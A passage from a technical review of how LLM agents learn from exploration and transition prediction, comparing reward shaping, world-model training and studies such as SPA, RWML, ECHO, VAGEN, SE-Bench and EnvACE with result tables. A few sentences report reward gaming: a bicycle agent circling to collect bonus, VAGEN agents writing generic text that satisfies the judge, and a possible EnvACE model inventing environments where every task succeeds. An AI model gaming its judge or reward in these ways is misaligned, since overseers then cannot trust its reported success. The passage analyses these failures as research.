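This helped agents with exploration training and generally harmed the others. The mixed Qwen3-4B agent's average rose from 77.2 to 79.5 per cent, while the agent with task training fell from 73.9 to 73.5 and the untrained model from 23.4 to 21.2. A poor explorer fills its prompt with partial or repetitive notes, which distract it. Even the mixed agent's notes lowered its performance when it had only 10 steps to explore.

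The quality of the explorer made a large difference. When the untrained Qwen3-4B carried out every task, notes from Claude Opus 4.5's exploration raised its success rate by 8.6 points on average, while notes from its own exploration lowered it by 2.2. Stronger models may also write clearer summaries, so coverage may not account for the whole difference. Exploration at deployment also takes dozens of steps before the agent starts work, so it makes most sense when the agent will do several tasks in the same place.

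### World-model training on ten million trajectories

The trials so far used models of at most 14 billion parameters for their main results, and usually one environment at a time. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Alibaba's Qwen Team (2026) trained models with 35 and 397 billion parameters to predict the results of actions in seven kinds of environment, including terminals, web search, software projects and Android phones. For phones and other graphical systems, the models use text descriptions of the screen instead of images. The team used more than 10 million interaction records.

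Training has three stages. The first continues the model's pretraining (general text prediction) on transitions and specialist text. The second uses SFT to teach the model to reason before it predicts. The third uses reinforcement learning, with predictions graded by fixed rules and a scoring guide. This order combines ideas from the smaller trials, since the model first learns the environment's wording and later earns reward for accurate predictions.

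Some of these predictions require reasoning. For example, to predict that a Python script will run out of memory, the model has to work out how large the script's arrays will become. The Qwen Team argues that this practice also builds the knowledge and reasoning an agent needs when it acts.

The team used its world models in two ways. First, a model simulated environments in which a separate agent trained on reward, much as a Dyna agent learns from imagined experience. The simulator could also deliberately make tasks harder, for example by returning only part of a search result so that the agent had to search again. Second, the team trained the world model itself as an agent, using environment prediction as a warm-up for reward training. The team reports that this warm-up improved performance on seven agent benchmarks, including TerminalBench-2.0 and two tests of software repair.

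This extends the case for early world-model training to larger models and a much wider range of tasks. It is weaker evidence for exploration, because the agent being trained did not gather the data by exploring its environment. The data came from other agents working on automatically generated tasks, public logs of people and programs using computers, and the company's earlier training data. The specialist text in the first stage could also explain some of the improvement.

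### Whether exploration has to come first

The next table arranges these methods by when the agent learns from transitions or exploration. The last column gives percentage success rates, first without the method and then with it. The baseline for early experience is imitation followed by the same reward training, and the baseline for exploration at deployment is the same agent starting work immediately.

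| Method | When | Source of data | Training signal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early experience | Before reward training | Alternatives tried at an expert's states | Next text or explanations, plus imitation | ALFWorld: 91.4 → 96.9 or 97.7 |
| Next-state SFT | Before reward training | The agent's own attempts | Exact wording of the next text | ALFWorld: 81.0 → 80.4; replication 78.3 → 60.8 |
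| RWML | Before reward training | The agent's own attempts | Reward for closeness in meaning | ALFWorld: 81.0 → 87.9; replication 78.3 → 84.4 |
| *Qwen-AgentWorld* | Before reward training | Over 10 million records from many sources | Exact wording, then graded predictions | Gains on seven benchmarks |
| ECHO | During reward training | The agent's own attempts | Exact wording of terminal output | TerminalBench-2.0: 2.7 → 5.2 and 5.2 → 10.8 |
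| Mixed exploration | During reward training | The agent's own attempts, with and without tasks | Reward for checkpoints found | Three environments: 68.4 → 70.9 and 73.9 → 77.2 |
| Exploration at deployment | After training | The place where the agent will work | None; the agent writes a summary | Three environments: 77.2 → 79.5 |

Agents gained from transitions and exploration at all three times, so a separate first stage is not necessary, and the SFT results show that it is not sufficient either. ECHO is the stronger challenge to the idea of exploring first. It uses the same kind of word-for-word target that failed as an early stage in ALFWorld, but it succeeds while the agent keeps practising its task. This practice may protect the agent's ability to act, although ECHO's main trials were in terminals, where the output may also be easier to learn from.

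Xu and colleagues come closest to testing prediction both before and during reward training. They added a next-state loss to reward training in ALFWorld, for an agent that had already been through RWML. Its average score barely changed, from 84.4 to 85.0 per cent, rising from 87.0 to 90.4 on familiar tasks and falling from 81.8 to 79.5 on unfamiliar ones. They did not try the added loss on an agent that had skipped RWML, so the result does not show whether prediction during reward training could replace the earlier stage.

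A designer who already has a task reward can first try adding prediction to reward training, which needs no extra interaction with the environment. A separate stage before reward training is more clearly useful when the reward does not exist yet, or when the agent succeeds too rarely for reward training to start. To test whether the order matters, researchers could train two copies of a model with the same number of environment steps and the same prediction loss, applying the loss before reward training in one copy and during it in the other.

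## Reward shaping and transition data compared

Reward shaping and an exploration stage are both ways to deal with a task reward that the agent seldom finds. In reward shaping, the older method, a designer who knows roughly what progress looks like adds extra reward for it, so the agent gets feedback long before it first succeeds. This extra reward is based on the designer's knowledge of the task, whereas the transition data collected during exploration come from the environment. That difference affects what the agent can reuse when the task changes.

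### A bonus for riding towards the goal

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, according to their account, which *Policy invariant explicit shaping* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2021) quotes. It earned the bonus while heading towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest of each circle.

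Klassen (2016) works through a small version in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The agent loses 1 point per step, gains 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for every step towards it. One step forward and one step back return the bicycle to the same place with a net gain of 1 point, since (−1 + 3) + (−1) = 1. Without discounting, the agent can repeat this until it has earned more than it could from any trip to the goal. If a step back also carries a 3-point penalty, the round trip loses 2 points, as it did before the designer added the bonus.

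### Shaping that keeps the best policy

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which estimates how promising the state is. For a move from s to s′, the agent receives the task reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. The potential of any state that ends the episode must be zero.

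Adding up the shaping rewards shows why this is safe. If an episode passes through states s₀, s₁, … s_T, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) from the second, and so on down the line. Only γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) remains, and because s_T ends the episode, its potential is zero and the total is −Φ(s₀). (If the episode never ends, γ^T shrinks towards zero and the total is the same, provided that γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded.)

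The total depends on where the agent started but not on anything it did. Shaping therefore changes every policy's expected return from a given state by the same amount, and the best policy stays the best. Klassen points out that nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling the task reward, can make a worse policy look best in some environment, unless the designer knows more about the environment.

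When the goal is at cell 4 of the corridor, a natural potential is the cell number, except at the goal, where the potential is zero. The table gives the shaping reward for each move with γ = 0.9. The last two columns show what happens if the goal moves to cell 0 and the designer keeps the same potential.

| Cell | Goal at 4: left | Goal at 4: right | Goal at 0: left | Goal at 0: right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
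| 0 | 0.0 | +0.9 | episode over | episode over |
| 1 | −1.0 | +0.8 | −1.0 | +0.8 |
| 2 | −1.1 | +0.7 | −1.1 | +0.7 |
| 3 | −1.2 | −3.0 | −1.2 | +0.6 |
| 4 | episode over | episode over | −1.3 | −0.4 |

With the goal at cell 4, the direct route from cell 2 gives rewards of 0.7 and then −3.0. The second reward is multiplied by the discount factor of 0.9, so the total is 0.7 − 2.7 = −2, which is minus the potential of cell 2. The loss of 3 on entering the goal cancels the potential the agent has built up on the way. If the designer forgot to set the goal's potential to zero, the agent would keep part of what it had built up. In a task where episodes can end in several places, this could make the agent prefer the wrong one.

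### A choice of starting values

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that a designer can get the same effect as shaping without extra reward, by changing the agent's initial action values. If one agent learns with shaping and another learns without it but starts with values higher by Φ(s) for every action in state s, both make identical corrections to their values given the same experience.

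In the corridor, for example, suppose the first agent starts with all values at zero and moves right from cell 2. It receives a shaping reward of 0.7 and its value for the next cell is zero, so its correction is +0.7 before scaling by the learning rate. The second agent starts with values of 2 for cell 2 and 3 for cell 3. It makes the same move and receives no reward, so its correction is 0.9 × 3 − 2, also +0.7. The proof repeats this step for every later update.

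The two agents also behave alike, because in any state their values differ by the same amount for every action, and most rules for choosing actions, including ε-greedy, depend only on which actions have higher values and by how much. Potential-based shaping therefore gives an agent with a table of values initial estimates of which states are worth reaching, which experience gradually corrects.

Wiewiora notes that an agent whose initial values are too low may take exponentially long to find a goal. In environments without randomness, optimistic initial values reduce this to polynomial time, as R-max's optimism about untried actions does. So the guarantee covers the policy the agent would eventually learn, but not how long learning takes.

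*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) measured this dependence using the ideal potential, which is each state's true value under the best policy. With this potential, every best action earns a shaped reward of zero and every other action earns less, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead. In a 25-by-25 grid, agents whose values started at or very near zero learned the route quickly, while those starting at 1 or −1 had not learned it after 100,000 steps.

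The two failures have different causes. When the values start at 1, trying an action lowers its estimated value, so the agent tries all the others, often several times. When they start at −1, a poor action tried early can look better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps choosing it.

The size of the potential also matters. For a task that gives a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, with values that start at zero, Müller and Kudenko's conditions require potentials between 0 and 1, so the corridor's cell numbers are too large. An agent's first step from cell 3 into the goal earns 1 − 3 = −2, whereas turning back earns −1.2, so after trying each once, the agent prefers to turn back. Dividing the potential by five fixes this. The step into the goal then earns 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, every other step right earns between 0.14 and 0.18, and every step back earns a negative reward.

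Discounting can also make the shaping reward negative for a step that slightly increases the potential. In a corridor of 21 cells with the cell number as the potential and a discount factor of 0.9, a step right from cell 10 gets a shaping reward of 0.9 × 11 − 10 = −0.1, even though it brings the agent closer to the goal at the far end. Müller and Kudenko show that any potential that varies continuously has some steps like this.

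To compensate for badly matched starting values, they add a constant to every potential except those of states that end the episode. They calculate it from the starting values and the usual reward per step. In their grid with a reward only at the goal, the calculated constant was the only one they tested that led to the best route within 250,000 steps. When each step cost 1 point instead, the agent learned very quickly in some runs with the calculated constant and never learned in others. The added constant had made ending an episode attractive even when the agent had merely run out of time.

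A neural network has no table of starting values for shaping to match. Untrained networks in these tests output values between about −1 and 1, and training on one state can change the values of states the agent has never visited. Shaping still helped in two standard control tasks, but in one of them, balancing a pole on a cart, any shaping constant above zero reduced performance almost to nothing.

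A designer may also have useful advice that cannot be expressed as a potential, such as "move right or down", because the advice is about actions and Φ is defined over states. Behboudian and colleagues examined an earlier method that learns a potential from such advice during training. Good advice made learning faster, but the method could change which policy was best, contrary to what its inventors had claimed. Correcting this error removed the gain in speed. Behboudian and colleagues' own method leaves the reward unchanged and biases the agent's choice of actions towards the advice, gradually reducing the bias to zero.

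### When the goal moves

Suppose the goal moves from cell 4 to cell 0 and the designer keeps the old potential. Moving left twice is now the best policy, and by the theorem, shaping does not change this. The shaping rewards on that route are −1.1 and −1.0. Their discounted total is −2, the same as on the direct route to the old goal.

But the agent receives these rewards one at a time. From cell 2, its first step right still earns +0.7 and its first step left earns −1.1, so an agent that starts with equal values soon prefers to go right, away from the new goal. Even beside the new goal, the shaped reward for stepping into it is 1 − 1 = 0, less than the +0.8 for stepping away. The agent has to visit the right-hand cells repeatedly, lowering their values each time, before it prefers to go left. It would have done better without shaping.

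The table of ten transitions needs no change, so an agent that knows the goal's new location can use it immediately. The designer could fix the shaping by replacing the potential with 4 minus the cell number, but this also requires knowing the new location.

The two methods can also work together. Searching backwards from the goal through the transition table gives values of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 for cells 1 to 4, which are the ideal potential. An agent that has explored can therefore compute a potential for each new task, so the designer does not have to write one.

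### How much information each signal carries

A reward that only marks success or failure carries at most one bit of information per episode, and less when one outcome is more likely than the other. An agent that succeeds 15 per cent of the time, close to the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model's rate in the Sokoban trials, receives an average of −0.15 log₂ 0.15 − 0.85 log₂ 0.85, or 0.61 bits, per episode. At a success rate of 1 per cent, the average is 0.08 bits.

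By contrast, the agent can learn to predict every observation. In the ECHO trials, Qwen3-8B's loss on terminal output from familiar kinds of task began at about 0.42 bits per token, so a thousand tokens contained about 420 bits that the model could not predict. Training reduced this to about 100 bits.

Many of those bits are irrelevant to the task. Terminal output includes times, process numbers and the names of unrelated files, and some of it, like the random coin flip, is impossible to predict however long the agent trains. An agent can also learn useful facts about the environment but miss the one it needs to choose its actions. In the corridor, an agent that initially assumes every move is equally likely to lead to any of the five cells gains about 23 bits by learning all ten transitions. Learning which end has the goal adds only one bit, but without it the agent has no reason to go left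 rather than right.

Potential-based shaping adds a reward at every step that the agent could calculate from the two states it has just seen if it knew the potential function Φ. These rewards therefore give the agent information about how the designer values each state, but nothing new about how the environment works. That information can be very valuable on the designer's task because nearly all of it is relevant.

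Researchers can use transition data as a target for a loss or as the basis of a reward, and these uses also differ in how much information they provide. Suppose a model assigns equal probability to each cell of a 6-by-6 board when predicting where a box will end up. If it predicts one cell and earns no reward, that rules out one cell in 36, which provides about 0.04 bits. Training it on the correct cell with SFT provides about 5.2 bits. A reward for correct predictions becomes informative only when the model already predicts correctly fairly often.

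### Rewarding predictions while the agent learns its task

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, added such a reward to the task reward. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters that sees its environment as images. At each turn it describes the current state, reasons about what to do, predicts the next state and acts. A separate language model compares the description and the prediction with the true states from the simulator. In its simplest form, the extra reward is

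r = 0.5 × (1 if the description is right) + 0.5 × (1 if the prediction is right)

The researchers first scored these texts with a network that measures how well a text fits an image, but the network was not sensitive enough to exact positions.

Asking the model to write descriptions and predictions helped even without a reward for them. Averaged over five kinds of task, agents that wrote both scored 0.76 after training, compared with 0.67 for agents that reasoned freely and 0.28 for agents that did not reason at all. The full method, which includes the extra reward, raised the average to 0.82. Most of that gain came from Sokoban, where the success rate rose from 61 to 79 per cent, while in FrozenLake it rose from 71 to 74 per cent.

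The full method also included a new way of dividing credit between turns, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the prediction reward. In a separate comparison of training curves, the prediction reward alone consistently improved on the basic method, but combining it with the new credit division was the most stable.

This reward is not potential-based, so the theorem of Ng and colleagues does not guarantee that it leaves the best policy unchanged. An agent can in principle earn more by prolonging the task to make more correct predictions, as the bicycle agent did by circling. VAGEN reports a different failure, in which some agents learned to write general statements that satisfied the judge without describing the particular state.

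Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared SPA directly with a prediction reward in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*, a revised version of the SPA paper. They reimplemented VAGEN for their text games and gave it the same sentences describing the board as SPA. Both methods trained the model on true current and next states, but SPA used SFT before reward training, while VAGEN used a reward during it. The table shows pass@1 in per cent.

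| Game and model | PPO with descriptions | With VAGEN's reward | SPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, Qwen-0.5B | 20.4 | 33.3 | 36.7 |
| Sokoban, LLaMA-1B | 31.6 | 47.4 | 53.0 |
| Sokoban, Qwen-1.5B | 52.7 | 44.5 | 59.8 |
| Sokoban, Qwen-3B | 26.2 | 31.9 | 49.7 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen-0.5B | 24.2 | 25.8 | 46.9 |
| FrozenLake, LLaMA-1B | 19.3 | 24.5 | 64.8 |
| FrozenLake, Qwen-1.5B | 27.6 | 37.7 | 70.9 |
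| FrozenLake, Qwen-3B | 24.7 | 30.7 | 41.3 |
| Sudoku, Qwen-0.5B | 4.5 | 0.1 | 18.2 |
| Sudoku, LLaMA-1B | 45.0 | 0.1 | 81.3 |
| Sudoku, Qwen-1.5B | 39.1 | 0.0 | 59.6 |
| Sudoku, Qwen-3B | 24.1 | 0.0 | 69.9 |

SPA did better in every row, but its lead varied widely. In Sokoban, it led VAGEN's reward by 15.3 points for Qwen-1.5B and only 3.4 for Qwen-0.5B. The smaller model's pass@8 scores were almost the same under the two methods, at 45.3 and 44.9 per cent. Each figure comes from one training run, so chance could account for the smallest gaps, but it is unlikely to explain the leads of 20 to 40 points in three of the four FrozenLake rows.

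VAGEN's reward beat PPO with descriptions in seven of the eight Sokoban and FrozenLake rows. The exception, Qwen-1.5B in Sokoban, is the case Chen, Zhu and colleagues quote when they compare the two methods. In Sudoku, adding the reward almost completely prevented learning, even for models that learned well without it. The cause could be a flaw in the idea, but it could equally be a badly chosen weight or another flaw in the reimplementation. The researchers acknowledge that their version may not show VAGEN at its best. They describe copying its prompts and prediction reward, but do not mention its method of dividing credit between turns.

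They tentatively suggest that the prediction reward interferes with the task reward, and that SPA avoids this by finishing its prediction training first. The comparison cannot confirm this explanation, because SPA also had extra experience and used a loss, which gave the model the correct text every time.

### What reward training failed to store

*SE-BENCH* (Yuan, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence that a loss can teach something a reward does not. It takes 268 functions from NumPy, a widely used Python library for numerical work, and gives them meaningless names. The function that computes a mean, for example, becomes "kocito". The test problems are easy for a model that knows the new names, which are practically impossible to guess. Qwen3-8B solved none of the problems in 64 attempts without the documentation. With the documentation in its prompt, it solved 85 per cent of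 those that need only one function.

During training, the model wrote its solutions with the documentation in front of it. The researchers then removed the documentation from the prompt and trained the model on those solutions, either by SFT on the correct ones or by GRPO. At the test, it had to work from memory. These are Qwen3-8B's average success rates in per cent:

| Training | Problems needing one function | Problems needing several |
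|---|---|---|
| SFT, documentation left in | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT, documentation removed | 39.6 | 11.6 |
| GRPO, documentation removed | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 54.4 | 17.9 |

The model could find correct solutions while it had the documentation, so it received rewards, unlike the model that never produced the film line. It still did not retain the names, so a lack of successes does not explain GRPO's failure.

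Yuan and colleagues then started from a version of the reward training that behaved like SFT and changed one part at a time. That version scored 51.0 per cent on one-function problems. Restoring the usual clipping of large updates reduced the score to zero, as did restoring GRPO's usual scoring, which makes below-average attempts less likely.

Clipping makes learning a new name slow. If a token has a probability of one in a million and each round of updates raises it by 20 per cent, reaching one half takes 72 rounds. This could explain progress too slow to notice, but not a complete lack of progress. The researchers leave the exact mechanism open, but suggest that the scoring's penalties for failed attempts erase weak memories before they can settle.

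Reward training was useful once the model had learned the library's function names. After SFT, 37 of 100 sampled failures involved invented methods for the library's arrays. After GRPO, 10 of 100 did, partly because the model had learned to write an explicit loop when it was unsure of a method. GRPO taught the model to use what it remembered more carefully, but did little to correct function names and arguments that the model had misremembered.

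The experiment comes closer to self-directed exploration when the model writes its own practice problems from the documentation. After SFT on its own solutions, the model scored 22.5 per cent on one-function problems. Absolute Zero, which uses reward to train a model on problems it sets itself, stayed at zero.

Randomly chosen names are an extreme case, however, because nothing a model already knows helps it guess them. How a box moves when pushed is much easier to infer. SFT on correct solutions also differs from SFT on transitions because it shows the model what to do as well as what exists.

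### An agent that plays its own environment

Task reward alone can improve an agent's predictions when the model starts with some idea of what will happen, as it did for SPA during PPO. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *EnvACE*, went much further and removed the environment from training altogether. One model plays both parts:

1. It reads the task and calls a software tool.
2. It switches roles and writes the response that the tool would return.
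3. It reads this response as if it were real and chooses its next action.
4. When the attempt ends, a program or another language model judges whether the task succeeded.
5. A version of GRPO uses that one result to train both the actions and the invented responses.

The method has no prediction loss and never compares an invented response with a real one. On τ²-Bench, a customer-service test, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model nevertheless scored 36.7 per cent after this training, compared with 30.0 before it and 31.2 after standard GRPO. When separate models played the two parts, the score was 35.5, so sharing one set of weights accounted for only 1.2 points of the 5.5-point gain over GRPO.

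The trained model could also rehearse a task before doing it. In single runs on the same test, two private rehearsals and a summary of them raised the score from 31.4 to 38.0 per cent. When the original model did the rehearsing, the score reached only 32.2 per cent, so extra thinking time explains little of the improvement.

EnvACE shows that reward training can teach an agent about its environment, but this does not contradict SE-Bench. Pretraining data contains a great deal about bookings, refunds and error messages, so a pretrained model can often produce a plausible response without further training, which reward can then reinforce. The data does not contain the fact that "kocito" computes a mean in SE-Bench, so the model is unlikely to produce a correct use of it for reward to reinforce.

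The results also don't show how accurate the invented responses were. Both roles share the same reward, so the model could raise it by inventing an environment in which every booking goes through. The gains on real tests suggest that it learned more than this, but those tests measure task success rather than the accuracy of its predictions.

### Three differences that are easy to confuse

Comparisons between shaping and transition data often mix up three choices. The designer can train predictions with a loss or a reward, can do so before or during reward training, and can give the agent general knowledge or hints about one task. The first two choices give four combinations, and researchers have tried all of them with language models:

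| | Before reward training | During reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the true text | SPA: large gains in most puzzle trials. Next-state SFT: no gain in ALFWorld | ECHO: gains in terminals |
| Reward for a correct prediction | RWML: gains of about six points | VAGEN: gains in its own tests, mixed results in SPA's |

Each combination has helped in some setting, so neither a loss nor an early stage is necessary. ECHO is also evidence against the idea that prediction always interferes with the task when the two are trained together, although it worked only when the prediction loss had a small weight. SPA and VAGEN differ in both loss and timing, so either or both could explain a difference between their results. Separating the two effects would require testing the other two combinations in the same games.

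Potential-based shaping gives the agent extra reward during training, but Wiewiora proved that, when the agent stores its values in a table, this is equivalent to changing the starting values beforehand. The timing therefore matters less than it seems to. Shaping of this kind differs from a transition table because Φ describes progress towards one goal, whereas the table describes the environment.

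VAGEN's reward is a form of shaping, but most of what it teaches is general. For example, a pushed box moves the same way wherever the target is. Because SPA and VAGEN teach much the same knowledge, SPA's lead is not evidence that general knowledge helps more than hints about the task.

A better test would compare SPA with a shaping potential based on the distance between the box and the target. The potential might well perform better on the original puzzles, since it contains the designer's idea of progress. The researchers could then change the goal, for instance to moving the box away from the target, while keeping the old potential. If SPA's early stage taught the model generally how boxes move, the SPA agent should adapt faster.

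## What the early stage changes inside the model

Two agents can score similarly after an early stage and very differently once both have trained on reward. The SPA agents even played worse after the early stage but better in the end, so that stage must have changed something their scores didn't reflect. To find out what, some researchers change one part of the early training, or edit the network afterwards, and check whether later results change. Others only measure how trained networks differ, which can suggest an explanation but cannot confirm it.

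### Predicting a terminal's replies

A recording of an agent at a terminal alternates between the agent's commands and the terminal's output. SFT on such recordings normally computes the loss only on the agent's part, so the model reads the output but never has to predict it. Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mask the Environment*, tested a method called ActObs, which counts both:

L = −(Σ log p(agent's tokens) + λ · Σ log p(output tokens)) / (A + λ · O)

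A and O are the numbers of agent and output tokens. Setting λ to 0 gives ordinary SFT, and ActObs normally sets it to 1. Suppose the model gives two agent tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, and one output token a probability of 0.2. The loss is 0.40 with λ = 0 and 0.80 with λ = 1. Predicting the output token better lowers the loss only with λ = 1.

All the agents learned from the same 50,000 recordings and then had identical GRPO training for 135 steps. The experiment tests whether learning the consequences of actions helps later reward training. A larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, produced the recordings, so the experiment does not test whether the agent should do the exploring itself.

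The researchers also varied the timing by having a third group of agents predict only the output on one pass through the recordings, then learn only the commands on a second. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after GRPO. The first four columns are for TerminalBench-2.0, and the last is for 225 code-editing tasks in six programming languages, which appeared in neither stage of training.

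| Model and SFT | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@8 | Pass@16 | Code editing, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, commands only | 4.5 → 5.6 | 10.4 → 11.1 | 14.0 → 14.0 | 16.9 → 18.0 | 1.4 → 9.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, both together | 4.4 → 7.2 | 9.9 → 12.5 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 18.0 → 19.1 | 1.0 → 13.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, output then commands | 4.4 → 5.3 | 10.1 → 11.4 | 14.2 → 14.7 | 18.0 → 16.9 | 1.9 → 10.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, commands only | 9.2 → 12.3 | 18.2 → 18.7 | 21.9 → 21.0 | 24.7 → 23.6 | 3.9 → 12.7 |
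| Qwen3-8B, both together | 7.9 → 11.0 | 16.1 → 19.3 | 19.7 → 23.6 | 22.5 → 27.0 | 4.4 → 14.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, output then commands | 8.3 → 11.9 | 15.9 → 19.3 | 19.8 → 21.7 | 24.7 → 23.6 | 3.2 → 12.6 |

ActObs did not have the best scores after SFT. After GRPO, it led at every number of attempts with the smaller model. With the larger one, it was slightly behind on single attempts but ahead from four attempts upwards. During GRPO, the pass@8 and pass@16 scores of the 8-billion-parameter agent trained only on commands fell, while those of the ActObs agent rose. The fall is the same narrowing that reward training caused in the puzzle games.

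The strongest result is the smaller model's 4.2-point lead in code editing, which is more than four times its standard error. The larger model's lead at pass@16 is less certain, at 24 of 89 tasks solved instead of 21. The ActObs agent solved five tasks that the other agent missed and missed two that the other solved, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 45 per cent of the time. The published error margins cover only repeated attempts by the same agents, not repeated training.

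Agents that learned to predict the output first and the commands second gained little or no benefit, although they had as much practice at prediction as the ActObs agents. In a related test, the researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter model on both outputs and commands for the first 100 of 781 steps, then on commands alone. Its pass@8 after GRPO was 19.1 per cent, compared with 21.0 per cent for the model trained only on commands. What a model learns early about its environment may therefore fade if other training comes before reward training.

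This doesn't rule out a separate prediction stage, because SPA and RWML both helped, and both went directly from prediction to reward training. In the early-experience trials, prediction still helped when the agent went on to imitate an expert, perhaps because the prediction data also showed what happened when the agent tried actions the expert had not.

The output also has to match the command. When the researchers paired commands with output from other recordings, pass@1 after SFT fell to 3.7 per cent. With unrelated computer logs, it was 7.9 per cent, the same as with true output. The researchers give no GRPO results for either version, so the experiment does not show whether the later benefit depends on true output.

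### Possible reasons for the difference

To look for an explanation, the researchers compared the gradients, the directions in which small changes to the weights reduce each loss fastest. At the start of SFT, the gradients for commands and output pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.83. Within 10 to 20 steps they were nearly at right angles, so learning commands no longer helped the model predict output. By the end of commands-only training, the gradient for output was about 41 times as large as the one for commands, whereas under ActObs it was about half as large. The commands-only model also predicted output worse than the original model did.

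These measurements show that commands-only SFT does not train prediction, but they do not show that this caused the weaker results after GRPO. The right angle also cannot fully explain why prediction got worse, because a small step at right angles to a loss's gradient leaves that loss almost unchanged.

The agents also differed in entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its next token. After GRPO, the larger ActObs agent had an average entropy of 0.78, compared with 0.72 for commands only and 0.68 for output first. Entropy was about equal across the agents at the start of a command, but the ActObs agent had higher entropy on later details, such as file paths and settings. In one task, the agent had to start a virtual machine that needed more than the default 128 megabytes of memory. Only the ActObs agent solved it, by changing one setting at a time, including the memory, until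 the machine started.

More random sampling after training is not enough to explain the ActObs agent's advantage over the commands-only agent. When the researchers raised the commands-only agent's sampling temperature from 0.6 to 0.64, its entropy matched the ActObs agent's, but its scores changed by at most 0.7 points and it solved no additional tasks. This result leaves open whether higher entropy during GRPO helped the ActObs agent find better behaviour to reinforce. Agents trained with ECHO's prediction loss during GRPO had even higher entropy, but at 8 billion parameters they solved fewer tasks than the agent that combined ActObs with ordinary GRPO.

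The evidence that prediction itself matters comes from varying the training. As the researchers raised λ from 0 to 0.05, 0.25 and 1, the larger model's pass@8 after GRPO rose from 21.0 to 21.3, 22.5 and 23.6 per cent, while pass@1 fell from 12.3 to 11.0 per cent. Predicting the output seems to have helped this agent solve a few more tasks but made it less reliable on those it could already do.

### Comparing the weights before and after each stage

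Xu and colleagues examined how RWML and reward training each change a model's weights in ALFWorld. They calculated the change from RWML by subtracting the original weights from the weights after RWML, and the change from the reward stage by subtracting the weights after RWML from the final weights.

A network layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights. Singular value decomposition splits any change to that matrix into parts, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction. Suppose RWML adds three times the first input to the first output, and reward training adds five times the first input to the second output. When the first input is 2, RWML raises the first output by 6 and reward training raises the second by 10. Both stages use the same input, but neither overwrites the other's result because they change different outputs.

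To test whether the real stages fit this pattern, the researchers identified the directions in which RWML changed the model most. They then edited the reward stage's change, either removing the part along those directions or keeping only that part, and retested the agent. The last two columns show results for the same edits applied to the change from reward training that started from the original model. All figures are success rates in per cent. The unedited agent trained with both stages scored 84.4.

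| Edit to the reward stage's change | After RWML: outputs | After RWML: inputs | From the original model: outputs | From the original model: inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove RWML's strongest direction | 86.2 | 87.1 | 82.5 | 83.3 |
| Remove its 500 strongest | 88.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 66.0 |
| Keep only its 500 strongest | 58.6 | 81.6 | 51.7 | 72.3 |
| Keep only 500 random directions | 49.9 | 41.1 | not given | 39.6 |

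Removing RWML's 500 strongest output directions did not hurt the agent's performance, so most of the reward stage's contribution lay in other output directions. Keeping only RWML's 500 strongest input directions preserved nearly all of the agent's performance, while keeping 500 random ones preserved little. The two stages therefore use similar input features but change the output in nearly orthogonal directions.

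The agent trained with RWML could also work without those input directions, whereas the change learned from the original model depended on them much more. Xu and colleagues infer that during reward training after RWML, the model learns alternative ways to use the input.

These edits to finished networks show which parts of the weights performance depends on, but not that this arrangement is why RWML helps. The paper also compares the strongest directions in each matrix. According to its labels, the comparison is between the two reward-stage changes, one made after RWML and one made without it. Their average overlap was 0.63 for inputs and 0.04 for outputs, on a scale from 0 (right angles) to 1 (the same direction). If two runs of reward training on the same tasks also write to nearly orthogonal outputs, separate outputs do not specifically indicate world knowledge.

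RWML's change was also unusually simple. When the researchers reduced it to a single pair of input and output directions per matrix, the full agent still scored 78.7 per cent. When they did the same to the reward stage's change, the agent scored only 45.0 per cent. But a simple change is not necessarily useful. An agent scores about 78.7 per cent without RWML, and next-state SFT made an even more concentrated change that ruined the agent.

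In another intervention, the researchers trained one copy of the model with RWML and another on reward, then merged the two changes without further training. The best of three merging methods scored 83.2 per cent, compared with 84.4 for running the stages in sequence and 78.3 for reward training alone. Neither stage came first in the merged model, so most of RWML's benefit in this trial may not depend on the order.

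The stages also affected how many different states the agents visited. After reward training alone, an agent visited an average of 8.1 per task. After RWML and reward training, it visited 9.7 in about the same number of turns. The original model visited 14.8, but it took more than twice as many turns and usually failed. Unlike RWML, SPA narrowed coverage.

RWML made the model less uncertain about the next text, whereas reward training from the original model made it more uncertain. Most of RWML's improvement survived later reward training, which eases the worry that reward training erases what an agent has learned about its environment, at least in ALFWorld. Xu and colleagues describe the connection between the weights and these behaviours as observational. It was also weaker in τ²-Bench, where the same pattern of directions appeared but keeping only the shared input directions recovered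 46.9 per cent of the improvement, compared with 71.8 per cent in ALFWorld.

### Maps that depend on where the agent goes

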